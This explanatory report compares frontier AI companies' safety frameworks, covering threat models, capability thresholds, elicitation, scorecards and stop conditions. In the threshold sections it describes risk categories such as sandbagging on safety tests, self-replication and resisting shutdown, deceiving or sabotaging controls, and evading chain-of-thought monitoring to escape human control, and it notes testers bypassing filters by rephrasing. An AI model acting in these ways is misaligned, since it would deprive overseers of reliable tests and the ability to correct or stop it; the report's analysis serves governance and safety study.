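# How frontier AI companies' safety frameworks track risks, assign governance roles and set stop conditions

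## What a frontier safety framework is and how its parts work together

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will look for severe risks from those models, how it will reduce them, and when it will hold a model back. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the limit of what AI can do at a given time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers dangers to national security and to public safety at scale. Everyday harms such as biased output mostly fall under separate company policies.

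### The shared sequence

Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company identifies a way a model could lead to severe harm and sets the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. It tests whether the model has reached that level and adds protections if it has. Someone then decides whether the protections are good enough, and if they are not, the company holds the model back until they are.

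A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and through whom. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff and outside experts begin with a catastrophic outcome, work back to the scenarios that could cause it, and then identify the abilities a model would need for each scenario. Depending on the threat model, the harm may come from an amateur, a state's weapons programme or a model that escapes its developers' control. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models.

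A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Amazon, for example, sets one at a model whose expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The instruction must go beyond what public research and internet search already offer. This added help is usually called "uplift", and researchers can measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one without. Such thresholds are practical because a company can test for an ability before release, while it could count actual harm only afterwards.

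Tests have to find the most a model can do, because an attacker may work much harder than an ordinary user to get results from it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out those abilities. Microsoft's testers may train the model further on the ability in question, connect it to tools or have several agents work together, and they are supposed to account for the resources that attackers in the threat model would have. Microsoft does this deeper testing only on models that first do well on broad benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs those benchmarks at several points in training, again before release, and at least every six months.

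Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as security, limits on use, monitoring and training the model to behave safely. Amazon distinguishes safety measures, which prevent users from accessing a released model's dangerous abilities, from security measures, which protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Both matter because someone who stole the weights could remove the safety measures. Amazon then tests the model again with the safeguards in place.

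Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. At Microsoft, the responsible executives receive a recommendation, which must argue that the risk has been reduced to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a procedure in which a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of senior staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a relevant threshold. For models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research,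 it extends the review to large internal deployments, in which the company uses the model itself, whether or not it releases the model to the public.

The last part is the stop condition, which states when a company must halt a particular activity and what it must do before resuming. Companies differ in which activities they promise to halt. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promises only not to deploy the model, so it could keep training it.

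An invented case shows the order. A company is training a model called Heron, and one of its threat models is a small group with some undergraduate biology that wants to make a known pathogen. Midway through training, Heron does unusually well on general science benchmarks, so the company runs closer tests on a copy without protections. Volunteers using Heron get much further on a harmless stand-in task than volunteers using only a search engine, and the company concludes that Heron has crossed its threshold. Engineers add a filter for dangerous questions and let fewer employees access the weights. Hired testers then get past the filter by rephrasing questions, so the executive in charge refuses the release. The team repairs the filter and tests it again, and this time the executive judges the residual risk acceptable. If every repair had failed, the stop condition would have prevented Heron's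 public release and, under some frameworks, halted its training as well.

Some companies depart from this pattern. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, relies mostly on the final judgement. It will go ahead with development, release or use only if it determines, with a margin of safety, that the risks are acceptable. The chip maker NVIDIA scores hazards instead of using capability thresholds. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) multiply each hazard's scores for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection or prediction. Each score can reach 4, so the maximum is 64. Engineers then add controls and score the hazard again. In a worked example, the score for a disinformation hazard falls from 49 to 5 once they block toxic prompts, limit the rate of use and watermark the output. NVIDIA said in the same document that it had no frontier models under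 development, so the scheme describes what it would do if it had one.

### Origin and spread

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to put it into practice, on September 19 of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

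In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in South Korea. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later. Microsoft says its framework stems directly from these commitments, and Amazon describes its own as consistent with them.

By December 2025 METR could compare twelve published policies. They came from the eight companies already named and from Magic (a start-up that builds coding models), Naver (South Korea), G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Cohere (Canada). METR looked for nine common elements. All twelve policies contained protections for released models, some arrangement for accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Elements that could force a company to act were less widespread. Nine policies had capability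 thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven contained a commitment to full elicitation, without which a company can fail to notice that its model has crossed a threshold.

METR counted how many policies had a passage on each point, and its figures don't measure how strict those passages are. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all revised their frameworks since METR made the comparison, so the figures are a better guide to what these policies generally cover than to their current wording.

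### The current versions

The table gives the latest framework found for each of the larger developers as of early December 2026. Meta's date comes from its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Company | Framework | Version and date | How it grades abilities or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | A separate threshold for each threat |
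| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 8, 2026 | Moderate or lower, high, critical |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | No number, June 30, 2026 | Risk tiers for each category |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number, February 2026 | Low, medium, high, critical |
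| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No number, February 2025 | One Critical Capability Threshold for each threat |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No number, August 2025 | Model risk classes 1 to 5 |

OpenAI's entry is the most likely to change soon. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it rated a model Critical for the first time, for its cybersecurity abilities. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include no replacement.

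The companies' terms overlap in confusing ways, especially "critical", and a model that is "critical" at one company may be rated a grade lower at another. At OpenAI, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must then have sufficient safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it could open unprecedented new routes, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In April 2026 the company added a lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which is meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn and colleagues write. Amazon's Critical Capability Threshold for weapons, which a model reaches if it enables a non-expert to build one, is close to OpenAI's High.

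Some terms are specific to one company. In its periodically published Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the risks of its models and explains why it is proceeding. Its automated R&D threshold applies to AI that could replace its researchers or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. OpenAI formerly used the term "scorecard" for a table rating a model's risk level in each tracked category, and now calls the corresponding documents Capabilities Reports.

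Several leading developers are missing from the table. The twelve policies METR had counted as of December 2025 included none from Mistral, the leading French developer, or from any Chinese company, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any of these companies may have published one since. Later safety ratings don't show whether a company has a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral both received failing grades in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but so did xAI, which has a framework.

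### In what sense the frameworks are voluntary

Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and the description fits all the companies' frameworks. Each company chooses the threat models, writes the thresholds, judges whether its own model has crossed one and appoints the people who decide. It can also rewrite the text, including deadlines it has missed. For example, Anthropic (2026) recounts that in 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It disclosed the lapse and, in the next version, extended the limit to six months for the sensible reason that rushing leads to poor elicitation.

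Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The first of those five dropped the promise to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and finds that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Such clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

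Safety frameworks are becoming less voluntary. California, for example, now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping their own policies separate from the documents they write for regulators, while Microsoft and xAI use a single document for both purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its legal document on May 28 under the name Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the name of Microsoft's framework. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Microsoft's change log links its 2026 revision to new rules in the European Union, New York and California. The revision added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the capabilities Microsoft tracks, but Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for either.

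## Which capabilities are tracked and where the thresholds lie

Before a company can set a threshold, it has to choose which dangers deserve one. The most explicit rule for this choice is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, and measures it before each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
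- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it once the event has happened.

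OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas currently qualify for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in April 2025, although a nuclear weapon could clearly kill thousands. It said that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so it cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

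OpenAI now lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a Research Category, its label for a capability that does not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Of the four others, long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. A model is sandbagging if it behaves significantly differently in safety tests than in real use. The last category, undermining safeguards, includes deception and sabotage of the controls on the model. OpenAI studies these abilities but sets no High or Critical level for them. Some matter mainly because they would make other findings unreliable. For example, a sandbagging model could look harmless on a biology test and still be able to help someone build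 a weapon.

Neither of the other two companies publishes a checklist like this in its framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's staff draw on internal lists of risks, their own expertise and outside research. They chose four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for machine-learning research and misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has four thresholds and promises to explain in its Risk Reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess.

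### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, uses far lower figures than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that framework's threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial harm. OpenAI says it chose the higher threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

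The lower figures barely change the thresholds. In the legal document, OpenAI's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat its High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and the top cyber tier repeats the Critical definition just as closely. The main effect is a longer list of subjects, which includes nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In principle, a model could help someone kill 100 people, which is well within the legal definition, without reaching High or the second tier.

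Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no general figure. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off but leaves the company free to decide later what counts as catastrophic.

### The thresholds compared

The table summarizes the thresholds in the three current frameworks. TCL and CCL stand for Google DeepMind's Tracked and Critical Capability Levels.

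| Threat | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | High: meaningful help for a novice in making a known threat | TCL: help for actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm. CCL: similar help, with severe harm |
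| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Stands in for a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human involvement | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this alone against many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes new kinds of attack | CCL: enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
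| AI research | Could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: like a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a sustained fivefold speed-up | CCLs: AI progress well above historical rates; full automation of any Google team that improves AI |
| Misalignment | Enough access, reliance and skill at subterfuge for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Research Categories only | TCL: enough stealth and awareness that a serious loss of human control cannot be ruled out |
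| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | CCL, exploratory: changes beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe expected harm |

For known weapons, all three companies set their thresholds around a similar person, someone with modest training or resources who could not succeed alone, but they differ in how much the model must help. OpenAI's High threshold requires help with creating the weapon, whereas Anthropic's requires help with both creating and deploying it. On paper, a model that could help someone create a weapon but not deploy it would reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

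Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model would add, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model made an attack that would kill a million people 0.1 percentage points more likely, it would add 1,000 expected deaths. This measure suits rare disasters because a small change in probability can add a lot of expected harm. But the company's framework gives neither probabilities nor the amount of expected harm that would count as severe, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

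Each company also has to state the baseline it compares the model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because if testers compared each model only with the one before it, many small gains could add up to a dangerous ability without any single comparison showing a large gain.

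Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3, in May 2026, to better match the threat it was worried about. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Under version 3.3, a model reaches it if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities can use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists. The weapon now needs only the potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. It is hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall, because the required damage is lower but the model must now replace an expert rather than just help.

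The frameworks disagree most sharply over cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can develop "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software maker, at every level of severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced for the first time that it could not rule out this level for a model.

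OpenAI also tracks hacking ability because a model that was good at hacking and could work alone for long periods might get past the company's own monitoring and isolated test environments. OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. So cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High calls for safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the new thresholds, particularly the cyber one. The worry is reasonable, since setting the cyber threshold too high would also delay the safeguards against misalignment.

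### Google DeepMind's two levels

CCLs concern severe harm, and the newer TCLs concern harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google DeepMind assesses and reduces the risk at both levels, but the process for TCLs is lighter. A model that reaches either level gets an assessment of its residual risk, and one that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case.

TCLs differ from the alert thresholds that Google DeepMind already used. An alert threshold is set just below a CCL to flag models that may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A TCL marks a level of capability that is dangerous in itself, even if the model never advances further.

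So far there are only two TCLs. The one for CBRN weapons describes the same actors and the same kind of help as the CCL above it, and the only real difference is between significant and severe harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the two-level design good practice but objects that Google DeepMind does not explain this difference. The objection is serious for anyone applying the framework, because two assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still place it at different levels.

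The other TCL concerns stealth, which is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, which is its ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting in which it is running. A model reaches the TCL if it has enough of both that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Uncertainty alone is therefore enough to reach the level, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The writer at GovAI considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right but finds the definition notably vague, with no indication of which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

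There is also no CCL for greater stealth. The higher levels in the same area concern AI research, so a model could become much better at evading oversight without reaching a CCL, as long as it did not speed up or automate that research. Flynn and colleagues partly explain why. Google DeepMind had earlier tried exploratory levels for deceptive reasoning, then focused on models that can do AI research, partly because a company would probably build such models into its own development work, where a misaligned one could do a lot of damage.

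### Misalignment and AI research at the other companies

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on both a model's capabilities and how people use it. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model might therefore fall below the threshold in a simple chat product but above it inside Anthropic, where it could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

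OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, but the company's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control. At the lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade many detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). At the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the risks of AI self-improvement.

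All three companies have thresholds for AI research, because a model that speeds up research could bring on the other dangers sooner than anyone could prepare for them. OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The leading indicator for its Critical threshold is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, the company produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

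Google DeepMind sets one critical capability level at the point where AI makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It sets another at the point where AI can fully automate any of its teams working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It can use records of its own progress, as well as tests, to judge whether a model has reached these levels. For weapons, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to get results from a model, but it does not expect any outsider to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself.

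### Anthropic's automated R&D threshold

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold nominally covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, the company tests only for AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess.

Either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and it must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. A doubling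 that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

"Double the rate" is easy to misread, because AI progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power:

3 × 3 = 9

Double the rate means two years of progress in one year. Two ordinary years would give

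9 × 9 = 81

so the company would need an 81-fold gain in a single year. An 18-fold gain, which is what a reader might expect from doubling 9, would amount to only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress. In general, if effective computing power normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, it has to grow by *g*² to meet the condition.

In this example, much of the extra progress might have to come from research. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the factor of 81. That would be three years of ordinary efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Doubling every researcher's output might not be enough because, as Anthropic notes, doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers with twice as many ideas may, for instance, still have to wait for the same chips to test them.

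Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In version 3.0, it set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was unclear, and Anthropic explained in April that it had meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast, rather than researchers becoming twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated this meaning, added the substitution route, and replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research.

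The new baseline caused a different problem. Suppose a company has been making 9-fold progress every year. Chips then become scarce, and the company would manage only 3-fold progress without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. Because 9 is 3 × 3, it is moving at double the rate it would have managed without AI. That meets the doubling specified in version 3.1, even though the company's overall progress has not sped up.

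In version 3.4, Anthropic excluded cases like this by also requiring progress to be double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The company in the example would therefore have to reach 81-fold progress. Anthropic also tightened the last part of the definition, so the trend must now seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under version 3.1, it was enough that it "could" do so.

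Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If other factors are slowing progress as much as AI is speeding it up, there may be a strong argument that the trend will continue. This argument depends on the slowdown lasting. If the chip shortage ended, the company in the example would already have powerful research tools and could speed up suddenly. Under version 3.4, the company would have had no warning from the threshold unless it had foreseen the change.

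Anthropic soon relied on the words "or expect". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

In March 2025, Anthropic set a lower threshold for AI research at the full automation of entry-level research work. By February 2026, it was finding this capability harder to rule out and said its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. It dropped the threshold when it rewrote its policy later that month. Anthropic still says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. One would be useful, because Anthropic's current threshold describes a point at which AI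 progress may already be very fast.

### Outcomes and test scores

Meta and xAI have set their thresholds in other ways. Meta still works back from catastrophic outcomes. In its 2025 framework, it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. Meta would rate a model critical if it made such an outcome possible, and high if it gave significant help but not enough to carry out the attack. Because of the word "uniquely", a model would not be critical if an attacker could do the same thing with other tools, however capable the model was.

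In its 2025 framework, since revised, xAI set numerical limits on test results. It aimed to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure makes a model state something it does not believe. Numerical limits leave little room for argument over whether a model has passed. But these tests measured how a model behaved with its safeguards on, so a model that was highly capable of harm could still pass. The limit on dishonesty was also very lenient.

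### What companies have added and dropped

Two companies have given self-replication less weight in their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason to apply stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company decided that the capability levels it had described did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. OpenAI used to track self-replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. In 2025, it kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category but made self-replication a Research Category because it judged that the threat model was not yet mature enough.

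The most disputed removal was persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the change in its headline. OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards that show where content came from. It also said that the risks did not fit its criteria, but not which criterion they failed. The most likely one is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can respond to it. OpenAI still prohibits political manipulation in its usage rules and investigates influence operations.

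The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had earlier defined Critical persuasion as content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Mowshowitz argues that society could not cope with a model that could produce such content, even with warning. Mowshowitz accepts that other teams and society at large should handle milder persuasion, but argues that a company must track a risk "long before" it becomes a problem.

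OpenAI's second reason is weaker than its first because a capability that fails the criteria can still become a Research Category if it could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear weapons and self-replication in that category but did not explain why persuasion should be treated differently.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a CCL for harmful manipulation five months later. Flynn and colleagues describe it as putting into practice the company's research on how AI systems manipulate people. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe additional expected harm.

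Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind thinks that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation and that the harm would come relatively slowly. It gives this as a reason not to require very costly security for such models, whereas OpenAI gave the need for a societal response as a reason to stop tracking the capability. The companies disagree mainly about whether testing before release is worthwhile. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sets no capability tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind has committed to testing for manipulation, although it says its exploratory threshold may change substantially.

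## How test results become a scorecard or a threshold finding

After a company sets its thresholds, its staff must decide whether a model has reached one. OpenAI began in 2023 with a simple table of ratings. The leading companies now write long reports instead, partly because test results alone seldom show whether a model has reached a threshold.

### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep a scorecard for four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to survive and improve without human help. OpenAI would rate each category low, medium, high or critical. A model's CBRN rating was low if the model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and medium if it gave experts meaningful help with a known threat. The rating was high if the model gave such help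 to someone with, for example, one introductory biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. It was critical if the model could help anyone make a known threat, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI gave each category two ratings. For the first, testers used versions of the model without safeguards, including copies they had trained further for the misuse in question. For the second, they ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards on. The ratings then determined what the company could do:

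- Release: OpenAI could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower.
- Development: it could make a model more capable only if every rating with safeguards was high or lower. Work to make the model safer could continue regardless.
- Security: if any rating without safeguards was high or critical, it had to strengthen its protection against theft of the model.

OpenAI based its security rule on the model's risk rating without safeguards, because anyone who stole the model could remove them. If that rating was critical, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

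Suppose OpenAI had rated an invented model called Tern as follows:

| Category | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Medium |
| CBRN weapons | High | High |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |

OpenAI could not release Tern, because its CBRN rating is still high with safeguards on. The three better ratings don't change this, because release depends on the worst one. The company could keep training Tern because no rating in the last column is critical, but the two high ratings in the middle column would require it to tighten security.

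Engineers then restrict Tern's advanced biology answers to vetted laboratories. OpenAI counted limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so it can release the model if this restriction lowers the CBRN rating to medium. After further training, Tern's cybersecurity rating without safeguards rises to critical. If safeguards lower it to high, OpenAI can keep developing the new version but can't release it. If the rating stays critical even with safeguards, OpenAI must stop any work that would make Tern more capable.

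The scorecard was easy to read, but its ratings with safeguards combined what the model could do with how well the safeguards worked. A filter doesn't remove an ability, so anyone who gets past the filter can still use it. OpenAI partly allowed for this by telling testers to look for the worst known case in the safeguarded model too. But a model that refuses most dangerous questions will score low on a test of such questions, even if a persistent attacker could get it to answer them.

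### The reports that replaced it

In 2025, OpenAI separated its assessment of a model's capabilities from its assessment of safeguards. A Capabilities Report now covers what the model can do and whether it has reached the High or Critical threshold. A Safeguards Report covers whether the protections reduce the risk enough. Safeguards can therefore justify releasing a model rated High, but they can't lower its rating. OpenAI publishes summaries in the system card, the safety document it releases with a major model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that attackers could use.

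Google DeepMind similarly assesses inherent risk before residual risk. It uses the inherent risk assessment, which considers the risk a model would pose without safeguards, to judge whether the model has reached a Tracked or Critical Capability Level.

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months that will "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Because a more capable model may appear between reports, the policy also provides for off-cycle updates on individual models, a procedure Anthropic refined in version 3.3. Covering all the models together makes sense for threats such as sabotage, where the danger depends on how widely staff use AI as well as on what any one model can do. But a reader who wants to know about one release may have to combine information from the last Risk Report, an update and a system card.

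### When companies test, and how much margin they leave

A test result describes a model on the day of the test, and a model in training keeps improving. In 2023, OpenAI said it would test before, during and after training, including after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, this rule would call for about three rounds of tests a year:

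2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Anthropic's 2023 rule also set a fixed interval between tests, initially three months and then six months from October 2024. A fixed interval is easier to plan for, but it allows more growth between tests when progress speeds up. At ninefold growth a year, effective computing power triples in six months. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold growth a year, effective computing power would grow ninefold in six months.

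Companies allow for this growth by leaving a margin below the threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are one example. Anthropic's first policy specified a buffer in numbers: its tests were supposed to show that a model would remain below the threshold even with six times as much effective computing power. If effective computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of months until it has grown sixfold is

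12 × log 6 ÷ log *g*

At ninefold growth, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, well over the six months between tests. At 81-fold growth, it lasts less than five months, so a company could use it up before its next scheduled test.

The buffer also requires a forecast, because testers can't run a model that doesn't exist yet. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not produce confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that it might need proper quantitative predictions in the future. That defence was reasonable for 2024, but it would be weak for any ability that can appear suddenly, because rough estimates from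 smaller models would be least reliable in that case.

### Getting the most out of a model

The same review found that, besides finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without changing the policy that named them, which arguably broke an ambiguous rule. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which they let the model try a problem several times and keep its best attempt.

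Repeated attempts can change a result completely. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and an attacker can tell a working answer from a broken one. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A tester who allows one attempt would see a model that usually fails, while the attacker would usually succeed.

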